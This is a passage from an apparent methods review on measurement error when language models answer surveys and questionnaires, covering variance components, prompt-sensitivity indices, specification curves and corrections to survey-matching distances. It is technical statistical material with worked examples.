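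Most of the gap comes from models, wordings and formats that raised or lowered everyone's depression scores. The variance between interviewees was 2.44. Averaging divides the model component of 6.94 by 11 models, leaving 0.63; the format component of 1.36 by three formats, leaving 0.45; and the wording component of 1.78 by five wordings, leaving 0.36. These shifts hardly affect which interviewees seem most depressed, but they greatly affect who scores above a threshold.

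In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were about equally good at ranking people with a positive screen above those without one. But at the study's threshold of 10 points, which is standard for screening, Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. In the same way, a model's distance from a country's average can change while the ranking of the models stays the same.

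In an exploratory analysis, Lin reset each configuration's threshold using 40 people's own questionnaire answers. This cut the chance that two reasonably accurate configurations gave different results for the same person from 40% to 20%. Survey evaluators usually can't do this, because there is no independent record of a model's opinions to calibrate against.

The wording component probably overstates prompt error, since one instruction told the models to rate a symptom as absent if the interviewee hadn't discussed it. That instruction changes the task, so the prompt containing it isn't equivalent to the others. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and frontier models may agree more closely.

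### Projecting from a small pilot

Evaluators can make these projections from a small pilot. Messing recommends running one that crosses the factors likely to vary in actual use, then doing the calculation for each affordable design. For a survey, a pilot with 20 items, four formats and three runs would take 240 answers per model. The pilot has to include at least two levels of every facet the evaluator might later increase, because data from one format, for example, can't show how much adding a second would help.

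Messing's formula predicts the standard error of an average score instead of a reliability coefficient. This standard error includes shared shifts from prompts and items, so it is closer to absolute error than to relative error.

He applied it to 141 chatbot replies that language-model judges rated for safety. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all three judges, five prompts and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

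The best design was different for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because most of the variance came from the questions. The design recommended from the projection was to add questions up to the study's pool of 200 before adding any prompts. At the larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking every question under a single prompt. Running each prompt three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the recommended design.

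Much of the gain on MMLU came from the single-prompt design running out of new questions. Questionnaires also have a limited number of items, and once an evaluator has used them all, adding new formats is often the best use of the remaining budget.

Messing also compared language-model judges with human votes on 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies. Averaging over three judges and five prompts helped more when the judges rated each reply on a five-point scale, which was less consistent than having them choose the better reply. Agreement with the voters rose from 67.0% to 72.5% for ratings and from 68.3% to 69.6% for choices.

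In the same data, a large sample can give false confidence. Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, counting only the uncertainty from the sample of reply pairs. With 2,000 pairs, these intervals contained the average over the study's 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time. Adding pairs narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, which could be some distance from the overall average. This result doesn't establish that the overall average was correct, and the human votes are a more independent check of that.

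### What averaging can't remove

Adding formats doesn't reduce a bias that all of them share. Suppose a model's answers are one point too high whenever "agree" comes first. If all ten formats put it first, their average is also one point too high. If the size of this bias differs between models, it adds to the variance component for models and makes the scores look more reliable. Putting "disagree" first in half of the formats would expose the bias and, if it reverses direction with the order, cancel it.

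Lin's data may contain errors of this kind. When every configuration had to flag the same number of people, two reasonably accurate configurations disagreed on 18% of the interviewees, while a configuration and the interviewees' own questionnaires disagreed on 24%. This suggests that the configurations share some errors, although mistakes in people's questionnaire answers could also explain part of the difference.

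A projection also assumes future prompts will resemble those in the pilot. Messing attributed only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts, but he used just four. He had excluded a fifth, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many replies ran too long and were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share to 70%. Excluding that prompt was reasonable because it broke the rules for an equivalent version, but the 2.7% therefore doesn't cover users who write prompts like it.

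Adding many similar formats doesn't solve this problem. Two of Hung's formats, the forced choice and the models' predictions of their own choices, agreed so closely that using both gives little more information than using one. If an evaluator expands a pilot with near copies of its formats, the formula will overestimate the improvement because it assumes each copy adds new information.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe a case where averaging hides the main result. They tested language models on science questions with 16 combinations of wording and option order. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points. A single average over both settings would show only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B. Li and Ni recommend averaging over wording and option order, but reporting results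 separately for any setting named in the claim, such as the number of examples. They also limit their statistical guarantees to the prompts they tested.

The number of formats needed also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, cites a similar result from schools, where a reliability of .90 required two writing prompts per genre for most pupils but four or five for those who struggled with writing. Ten formats may likewise be enough to compare models from different developers but not successive versions of one model. If the model component in the worked design fell from 10 to 2.5 and nothing else changed, relative reliability with ten formats would fall from 0.84 to 0.57.

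Cached replies can distort the estimate of how many runs are needed, as well as the retest results. In Anand's study, the service that connected to the models initially returned cached replies for 99.8% of the repeated prompts. The estimated variance between runs would have been zero, and a projection based on it would have shown no benefit from repeating the prompts.

An evaluator can test a projection by leaving a few formats out of the pilot and collecting answers in them later. If the models' scores in the new formats differ from their pilot averages by much more than projected, the pilot's formats were too alike.

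## Comparing prompt noise with differences between models or personas

Prompt noise of half a scale point is a serious problem if the models differ by a quarter of a point, and a minor one if they differ by three points. Some researchers therefore combine the two in a single index instead of estimating every variance component. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, calculate how much of the explained variation in answers comes from the prompt rather than the persona. Nguyen and Ahmad divide the noise in one model's answers by the spread between models. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, calculate how much of the total variation comes from each choice a researcher makes in setting up a prompt.

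| Index | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact share | Variation due to four parts of the prompt | The same variation plus the variation between personas |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | Standard deviation across runs plus standard deviation across prompts, for one model and item | Standard deviation of the models' average answers to that item |
| Eta-squared | Variation due to one choice, such as the model or the framing | All the variation |

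### Five personas and 625 ways to ask

Schwager and colleagues gave 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulation and callousness. Each model played five personas from Nemotron, Nvidia's collection of invented people.

For each item, the researchers prepared five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the instruction, the item itself and the option labels (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining these gives 5⁴, or 625, prompts per persona and 3,125 per item. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the five options instead of sampling answers, so each prompt produced a full distribution with no run-to-run noise.

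They compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, it depends on how far the answers move. If a model is certain of its answer under both prompts, the Jensen-Shannon distance is the same whether the answer changes from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 points for the smallest Ministral model to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen model. The largest Llama and Qwen models varied less across prompts than the smallest ones, but the larger Ministral and Gemma models varied more than their smaller versions. In most models, changing the instruction or the option labels shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona.

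A short distance doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Some parts of the prompt had almost no effect on Llama-3.2-1B, and Schwager and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to process those parts.

### Dividing distances into shares

To compare these shifts with the differences between personas, the researchers used a method that Anderson (2001) developed for ecologists comparing whole communities of species. An ordinary analysis of variance adds up the squared distances between each observation and the average. Anderson's method gets the same total by adding up the squared distances between all pairs of observations and dividing by the number of observations. The analyst therefore needs only the distances between pairs and can use any measure of distance.

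For $N$ prompts, with a distance of $d_{ij}$ between the answers to prompts $i$ and $j$, the total variation is

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2$$

The variation within the levels of one component, such as the option labels, uses only pairs of prompts that share a label set. With $n$ prompts per label set,

$$SS_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{same labels}} d_{ij}^2$$

The share due to the labels is $(SS_T - SS_W)/SS_T$. Schwager and colleagues calculate this share for each component. Their artifact share is the sum of the four prompt components' shares, divided by that sum plus the persona's share.

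Two invented cases show what it measures. In each, a model plays two personas with two sets of labels and is certain of every answer, so the Wasserstein distance is just the difference between the answers:

| Effect of switching to letters | Persona A, numerals | Persona A, letters | Persona B, numerals | Persona B, letters | Persona's share | Labels' share | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
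| Raises every answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Moves both personas to the midpoint | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the squared distances between the six pairs add up to 20, and dividing by four prompts gives a total variation of 5. Each persona has one pair of answers with a squared distance of 1, so the variation within personas is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the personas' share is (5 − 1)/5, or 80%. Each label set has one pair with a squared distance of 4, so the variation within label sets is 4/2 + 4/2 = 4, and the labels' share is (5 − 4)/5, or 20%.

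In the real data, the artifact share exceeded 50% on many of the Big Five items, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. It was higher on the Short Dark Triad, where the median item had an artifact share of 80% to 100% in most models. Schwager and colleagues conclude that none of the models was robust enough for this kind of questionnaire study.

### What the artifact share leaves out

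The invented cases also show that the index doesn't track how much the labels change the gap between personas. In the top row, changing the labels shifts both personas equally, so the gap is 2 points with either set. A researcher comparing the personas would reach the same conclusion both times, even though the artifact share is 20%. In the bottom row, the artifact share is 0%, but the personas are 4 points apart with numerals and identical with letters.

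This happens because the index includes only the average effect of each component and omits the interactions that lower relative reliability. The artifact share is therefore more useful for claims about the level of a persona's answers, such as how close they are to those of a human group.

Schwager and colleagues acknowledge the omission and report that interactions account for a large part of the variation. Their design has no run-to-run noise, so all the variation within a persona comes from the prompt, either through average shifts or through interactions. Subtracting the persona's share from 100% therefore gives the full share that depends on the prompt, including interactions, which is 20% in the top row and 50% in the bottom row. This figure is never lower than the artifact share, so leaving out interactions makes the models look less sensitive to the prompt than they are.

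The 50% threshold has no special meaning, because the index compares the sum of four prompt components with a single persona component. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each prompt component explained 6%, the artifact share would be 24/44, or 55%, even though the persona explained more than three times as much as any one prompt component. Adding option order, which the study didn't vary, could raise the artifact share but not lower it.

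### Weak personas and unequal variants

A low persona share can also mean that the persona description gives the model little relevant information. One of the five personas is Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys DIY, street photography, yoga and mentoring, and who puts off reviewing her finances. A human actor given this description would have to guess whether she is talkative, and would have even less idea whether she manipulates people. Schwager and colleagues accept that such descriptions may not be detailed enough for these questionnaires, which may be one reason the Short Dark Triad did worse.

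*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared two models' answers to World Values Survey items with and without a demographic description of an American respondent. Adding the description changed the answers only a little on most items, but much more on a smaller set. When the persona doesn't bear on an item, an artifact share of 90% is not a sign of an unstable model. To check whether a model can follow a persona at all, an evaluator could add two personas described as having opposite levels of the trait.

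Some of the variants are also not equivalent, because a person would have a reason to answer them differently. One rewording of Antonia's description adds that she puts human connection above everything else and struggles with money. The first addition is directly relevant to items about sociability. One instruction variant tells the model to answer in a way that matches its description, and another includes a sample statement about liking to spend time with others.

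Rewording the personas had among the smallest effects, so it can't explain the main result. Changing the instructions had a larger effect, some of which may come from how strongly each instruction directs the model to the persona. The effect of the option labels is the clearest evidence of error, because changing them from A–E to a–e is no reason to answer differently.

Any such index depends on the prompt variants tested. A different set of five instructions could raise or lower the artifact share without any change in the models. Similarly, *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that studies comparing prompts to find the best one can identify only the best of a limited set that reflects the researchers' own intuitions.

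The results could also depend on how the answers were read, since the probabilities of option labels can differ from what a model would write. Most of the models gave 10% to 15% of their probability to text other than the listed options, and two Ministral models gave more than 30%. The researchers discarded that probability and rescaled the rest. But Qwen3-8B gave the options 99.9% of its probability, and its answers still moved by an average of 0.63 points between equivalent prompts, so stray text doesn't explain the movement in that model. Whether the artifact shares would be as high with written answers, or in much larger models, remains untested.

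### The cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad studied differences between models rather than between personas. They built on Tao and colleagues, who had placed five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart political scientists use to compare countries' values.

The map starts with ten survey items. They cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities that children should learn. Tao and colleagues took 393,536 people's answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart and standardized each item. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation. The two leading sums become the axes, after rescaling:

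$$x = 1.81 \times PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \times PC_2 - 0.01$$

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize well-being and tolerance. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The two axes together capture 39% of the variation in the ten items, so two respondents can share a position and still disagree on many questions.

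A model's ten answers go through the same standardization and weights. Tao and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's position over their ten descriptions of the respondent, all in the same neutral tone. That position was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from the 107 countries and territories was 2.42.

Nguyen and Ahmad used each of those ten descriptions in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), making 30 prompts. The friendly prompts invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones told it to answer directly and decisively. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

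Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study. This was the largest shift of any model, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Part of Mistral's shift may come from missing answers. It gave a usable answer to the God item under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so the averages for different tones may cover different descriptions.

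On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models towards self-expression and secular values. Like other shifts that the models share, this mainly affects comparisons between models and countries.

Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer at least one of the ten items needed for a position. Llama3.1-8B did not answer the items on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, never answered the one on national pride.

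### The noise-to-signal ratio

For each model and item, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{seed} + \sigma_{prompt}}{\sigma_{culture}}$$

Here $\sigma_{seed}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, and $\sigma_{prompt}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. $\sigma_{culture}$ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the item. Despite its name, it doesn't use any data on human cultures.

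On the God item, the standard deviation of Gemma2-2B's answers was 1.62 across runs and 1.52 across prompts, and the standard deviation of the models' average answers was 1.90. The ratio of Gemma2-2B's combined noise to the variation between models is (1.62 + 1.52)/1.90, or 1.65. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure because the noise is then larger than the differences between models.

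The ratio was undefined for three of the 120 combinations of model and item because of refusals. It exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117 (42%), and the median was 0.87. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six items and had a median of 1.14, while GPT-4o-mini's exceeded 1 on only two and had a median of 0.00.

Partial refusals can still distort the ratio. The highest ratio, 5.56, is for AceGPT on the abortion item and is based on five usable answers from ten runs and nine from 30 prompts.

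An item's wording can also change the ratio. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals. The item's median ratio was 1.45, the highest of the ten. When they restored the original survey wording, the median fell to 0.95. They conclude that a convenient paraphrase can hide one problem and create another. The median could have fallen without the models becoming steadier, though, because the spread between models may also have changed. That spread is the denominator for every model, so a change in one model's average answer can raise or lower all 12 ratios.

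### How much noise is too much?

The formula adds two standard deviations, but independent errors combine by adding their variances. For Gemma on the God item, the combined noise is then √(1.62² + 1.52²), or 2.22, instead of 3.14, and the ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.17. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as a conservative upper bound. It is conservative for showing that a model is reliable, but it makes it too easy to conclude that a model is unreliable. When we recalculate the ratios from their published standard deviations, 37 of the 117 exceed 1 instead of 49.

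The formula may also count sampling noise twice for the two GPT models, because adding $\sigma_{seed}$ assumes that the spread over prompts doesn't already include it. These models used OpenAI's default temperature throughout, so their answers to the 30 prompts also contained sampling noise. The open models answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0, so their differences came from the wording. On the happiness item, GPT-4o had a standard deviation of 0.32 over runs and 0.38 over prompts, and the spread between models was 0.59, which gives a ratio of (0.32 + 0.38)/0.59, or 1.19. If the 0.38 already includes the sampling noise, the ratio should be 0.38/0.59, or 0.64.

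Claude's noise across runs was 0 on every item because of how the researchers queried it, and they warn that its ratios are lower bounds.

The spread between models is uncertain as well. With 12 models, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate, if the averages are normally distributed. Even if we know the noise exactly, a published ratio of 1 is therefore compatible with a true ratio from about 0.6 to 1.4. The models' averages also contain some of the noise in individual answers, which inflates the spread and makes the ratio too low. This effect is small when an average covers 30 answers but can be large for a model that refused most of the prompts.

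Models can also share a clear tendency when the ratio is above 1, because the ratio, like the bias share, doesn't measure what all the models have in common. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in the self-expression half, and noisy differences between models are not evidence against that shared lean. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving items with a ratio above 1 out of cultural comparisons, but a small spread between models raises the ratio, so this rule could discard the items on which the models agree most closely.

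A low ratio can be misleading too. On the homosexuality item, Claude's ratio was only 0.57 because the models' averages differed so much. But Claude answered 25 of the other 29 prompts differently from the first prompt.

The ratio is easier to interpret as a reliability. If we combine the noise as variances, a ratio of 1 means that the error variance equals the true variance, so a single answer has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. That is poor, but the map uses averages. Averaging 30 answers with independent errors divides the error variance by 30, which raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 1/30), or 0.97.

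The 30 prompts are not really independent, since ten share each tone. In the extreme case where all the noise comes from tone, the average contains only three independent errors:

| Ratio, with noise combined as variances | One answer | Average of 30 independent prompts | Average of 30 prompts, if all the noise comes from three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
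| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The actual reliability of the averages probably lies between the values in the last two columns. Both columns give absolute reliability, which counts shifts that all the models share as noise, so a ranking of models under the same prompts would be at least as reliable.

The ratio of 1 is thus a reasonable warning against relying on one answer to one prompt, but it doesn't show that an average over many prompts is useless. Nguyen and Ahmad's other recommendations are sounder. They say that a position on the map should come with a margin of error, and that researchers should choose their prompts in advance and report results for at least one alternative tone.

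As with the reworded personas, some of what they count as noise may be a sensible response to the prompt. For example, one of the ten descriptions they took from Tao and colleagues is "a world citizen", and someone playing that role has a reason to express less national pride than "an average person" would.

### Specification curves

Long before language models, social scientists knew that two researchers can analyse the same data in different but equally defensible ways and reach different conclusions. Crainic and colleagues adapted a tool for this problem, the specification curve. The researcher lists the defensible analyses, runs each one and plots the estimated effects from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each estimate.

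*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports 4,392 analyses that AI agents ran on one survey dataset on immigration and welfare, varying the outcome, the statistical method, the countries and other choices. Some estimates were positive and others negative. The sign depended on combinations of choices, and no single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones.

For language models, the prompt adds another set of choices. Crainic and colleagues varied the model, persona, question framing, tone of the system prompt, temperature and number of examples in the prompt. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They looked at the partisan gap, the difference between models' answers for Democrats and for Republicans.

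The gap went in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two items and in 83% on the third. The threshold for a chance result, estimated by shuffling the data, was about 49%, so the direction of the gap is well established.

On the items that the researchers considered well posed, the models' gaps between the parties were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those between actual voters. A simulation can therefore get the direction of the gap right under nearly every prompt and still roughly double its size. Averaging over more prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

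Other effects are less consistent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 configurations. The effect was negative in some configurations, absent in others, and in others stronger than researchers usually find in people. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring or none, depending on which of several equally defensible sets of models, prompts and questions they chose. Not all of this spread is noise, because the configurations also differed in the questions and in how far the anchor was from a plausible answer.

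The percentage of specifications that agree depends on which ones the researcher includes. Each specification counts once, so adding five near copies of a prompt that gives the expected answer raises the percentage without adding real evidence.

### Eta-squared

Crainic and colleagues used eta-squared to find out which choices mattered most. Eta-squared is the sum of squares for one choice divided by the total sum of squares. It equals the shares in Anderson's method when each answer is a single number and the distance between answers is their ordinary difference.

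On gun control, the framing of the question had the largest effect (eta-squared 0.160), followed by the choice of model (0.065). The choice of model had the largest effect on the other two items. Testing only one item might therefore mislead an evaluator about whether to focus on varying the framing or adding models.

On gun control, no choice other than framing explained more than 6.5% of the variation. If the six choices are the only ones varied and the design is balanced, their separate effects add up to at most 16% + 5 × 6.5%, or 48.5%. More than half of the variation must then come from interactions and noise, as in the study by Schwager and colleagues.

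Eta-squared also tends to exaggerate effects in small studies, because random differences between groups add to the sum of squares. In the earlier example of three models answering one item in four formats, the sums of squares are 8 for models, 6 for formats and 4 for the residual. Eta-squared for format is therefore 6/18, or 33%, while the estimated variance component was only 23% of the total. This gap matters less with hundreds of specifications.

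If framing accounts for a large share of the variance, that share is error only if the framings are equivalent. For example, a gun control question that mentions school shootings is not equivalent to one that mentions self-defence.

### One dataset, three impressions

The three indices can make the same answers look stable or chaotic. Suppose several models answer one item in many formats, and the variance components are 10 for model, 4 for format, 8 for model × format and 3 for run:

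| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact share | 4 / (4 + 10) | 29% |
| Eta-squared for format | 4 / 25 | 16% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | (√3 + √12) / √10 | 1.64 |
| Relative reliability of one answer | 10 / (10 + 8 + 3) | 0.48 |
| Relative reliability over ten formats | 10 / (10 + 0.8 + 0.3) | 0.90 |

The √12 is the standard deviation of one model's answers across formats at temperature 0, which combines the format and model × format components.

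A single answer is a poor basis for ranking the models, but an average over ten formats is a good one. The artifact share and eta-squared make format look like a minor nuisance, while the noise-to-signal ratio makes the item look unable to distinguish the models at all. A reader can calculate every figure in the table from the four variance components, but can't recover the components from a single index. For example, the artifact share would be 29% whether the model × format component were 0 or 80, but the reliability of one answer would be 0.77 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

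## Carrying measurement error into a survey-matching score

A survey-matching score measures the distance between a model's answers and a population's, and it can be unreliable even when the answers are reliable. Suppose models' true scores on the God item have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 4/4.25, or 0.94. A model with a true score of 6.5 is closest to Slovakia, whose mean is 6.4, but it will look closer to the United States, whose mean is 6.7, whenever its observed score is above 6.55. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 46% of the time. The same errors would almost never make the model look closer to China, whose mean is 2.8.

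### Error adds to the distance

Error also makes distances larger on average. Let $T$ be a model's true score on an item, $E$ the error and $H$ the human mean. The observed squared gap is

$$(T + E - H)^2 = (T-H)^2 + 2(T-H)E + E^2$$

If the error averages zero over equivalent prompts and runs, the middle term averages zero too, and the last term averages the error variance. The expected squared gap is therefore

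$$(T-H)^2 + Var(E)$$

This can reverse the order of two models:

| Model | True gap | True squared gap | Error variance | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Model Y is closer to the population, but it looks farther away because its answers vary more. Adding items doesn't correct the ranking. If every item had the values in the table, a 1,000-item questionnaire would give averages very close to 0.68 and 0.85, and the evaluator would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

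Averaging each model's answers over several prompt variants before calculating the gap helps. With four independent variants, the error variances fall to 0.01 and 0.12 and the expected squared gaps are 0.65 and 0.48, so model Y comes out closer.

When an evaluator compares one model with several countries, the model's error variance adds the same amount to every squared gap. The expected order of the countries is therefore correct, but a single measurement can still produce the wrong order, as in the example of Slovakia and the United States.

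### Two ways to correct the distance

The evaluator can estimate the error variance and subtract it. If a model answers an item under $n$ variants, with a mean of $\bar{x}$ and a sample variance of $s^2$, the corrected squared gap is

$$(\bar{x} - H)^2 - \frac{s^2}{n}$$

The other method is to split the variants into two halves, calculate the gap in each half, and multiply the two gaps. Independent errors don't add to this product on average, because a high error in one half is equally likely to be paired with a high or a low error in the other.

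Suppose a model answers 5, 7, 6 and 8 under four variants, and the human mean is 5. The model's mean is 6.5, so the uncorrected squared gap is 2.25. The sample variance is 1.67, and subtracting a quarter of it gives 1.83. The second method splits the answers into two pairs and multiplies their mean gaps. The pair 5 and 7 has a mean gap of 1, and the pair 6 and 8 has a mean gap of 2, so the product is 2. The other two ways of splitting the answers give 2.25 and 1.25. The three products average 1.83, the same as with subtraction.

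Both methods assume that the errors average to zero and that the variants are independent. Neither removes a bias that all the variants share, such as one caused by always listing "agree" first. If the variants come in pairs that share an instruction, both members of a pair should go in the same half.

A corrected squared gap can be negative. In the example, a human mean of 6.5 would give 0 − 0.42 = −0.42. As with negative variance components, the evaluator should keep these negative values when averaging over items instead of replacing them with 0.

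The formulas apply only to squared gaps between means, but the same idea works for correlations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in 90 societies rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They correlated each model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. Because measurement error lowers a correlation, they split both the survey respondents and the model's repeated answers into halves, estimated the reliability of the survey averages and the model's estimates, and corrected the correlation for both.

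Correcting for unreliability raised the average correlation from .27 to .32 for GPT-5 and from .24 to .33 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gained more because its averaged answers were less reliable (0.59 compared with 0.77), but its resulting lead of .01 is too small to rank the two models. The repeated answers all came from the same prompt, so the correction doesn't cover error from prompt wording.

### Error in the human survey

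The human mean comes from a sample of people, so it also contains error. Its error variance adds to the expected squared gap in the same way as the model's.

The sampling error in a whole country's mean answer is usually small in the World Values Survey. Libovický lists sample sizes from 1,200 in Czechia to 3,036 in China. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 3 on a ten-point scale, the error variance of the mean is 9/1,200, or 0.0075, for Czechia and 0.003 for China. Survey weights usually make this variance somewhat larger.

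The error matters much more for small groups. With 50 respondents, the error variance is 9/50, or 0.18, so a small demographic group looks farther from every model than a large one with the same opinions. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, a typical society's average for a scenario came from 54 ratings. They estimate that about a fifth of the variance between societies in these averages was sampling noise, so even perfect estimates would have correlated with the survey at only about .90.

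When an evaluator multiplies the gaps from two halves of the prompts, both gaps normally use the same human mean, so the error in that mean remains in the product. The evaluator can avoid this by also splitting the respondents and comparing each half of the prompts with a different half of the respondents.

### Divergences from too few runs

Some scores measure the distance between whole distributions, and too few runs can also make this distance too large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing each of ten options. In ten runs it will usually miss several options and repeat others, so the observed distribution looks uneven.

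For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, we can separate this effect exactly. Let $p$ be the model's true probabilities, $\hat{p}$ the shares observed in $n$ runs, and $q$ the human shares. Then

$$E[KL(\hat{p}\,\|\,q)] = KL(p\,\|\,q) + E[KL(\hat{p}\,\|\,p)]$$

The last term is the bias. With $k$ options and a large number of runs $n$, it is about $(k-1)/(2n)$, using natural logarithms. For the model with ten equally likely answers, the bias is 2.30 with one run, 0.53 with ten and 0.05 with 100. The bias is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, so using few runs again favours the steadier model.

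For comparison, Libovický found a divergence of 0.07 between the United States and Britain and 0.44 between Germany and Iran. The divergence in the other direction, from the human shares to the model's, is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people chose. Researchers then add a small constant to every share, and the score can depend heavily on that constant.

Libovický also measured how many runs a Llama 3 model needed for a stable result. The mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 runs. An error of that size is more than half the 0.009 difference between the United States and Britain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence took several hundred runs to settle. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten runs.

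Always taking the most probable text (greedy decoding) removes the noise but can introduce a fixed error. The model in the earlier example, which gives 5 a probability of 51% and 7 a probability of 49%, has an average answer of 5.98, almost identical to a human mean of 6. With greedy decoding it always answers 5, so the squared gap is 1. Neither correction removes this error.

In Libovický's American comparison, greedy decoding gave a larger mean squared difference than sampling for all four models, with or without reasoning before the answer. The gap was as small as 0.005 in one case and largest for Mistral with reasoning. In the published table, sampling also gave a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence in seven of the eight cases, although the paper's text describes the opposite pattern. The four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size in larger models.

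### Uniform answers and diffuse populations

A survey-matching score can be repeatable and still reflect almost nothing about the model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) demonstrate this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. They read each model's answer from the probabilities of the option labels.

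All the models favoured or avoided the label A to some extent, and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. To remove this bias, the researchers presented the options in every possible order, up to 5,000, and averaged the results. The base models, which had no training to follow instructions, then gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question.

If a model always picks option A, and each answer is listed as A equally often, its answer distribution averaged over all orders is uniform. Averaging has correctly removed the bias toward A, but the uniform distribution doesn't reflect any opinion.

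Uniform answers still match some populations better than others. Suppose 55% of one group and 90% of another say yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that picks either answer with equal probability is 5 points from the first group and 40 points from the second, so it appears to represent the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models matched American states and demographic groups better when those groups' answers were more evenly spread. The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center and in the World Values Survey.

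The pattern offers a simple explanation for some earlier findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the same surveys, the groups closest to the models had the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, and the two poorly represented groups had the least evenly spread.

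Models trained to follow instructions gave less uniform answers, but these were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This evidence is now mainly historical, since the newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3. The study also read answers from label probabilities, which has the problems already described. Census questions are a strange test of opinions, since a model has no sex or health insurance and might reasonably spread its answers across the options. But the study suggests a check that takes almost no work. The evaluator can calculate the score that uniform answers would get for each population and see whether the model does better.

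### Stability, extrapolation and steering

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested newer and larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined whether a cultural match holds when the format changes, whether a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and whether a prompt can steer a model towards a particular country.

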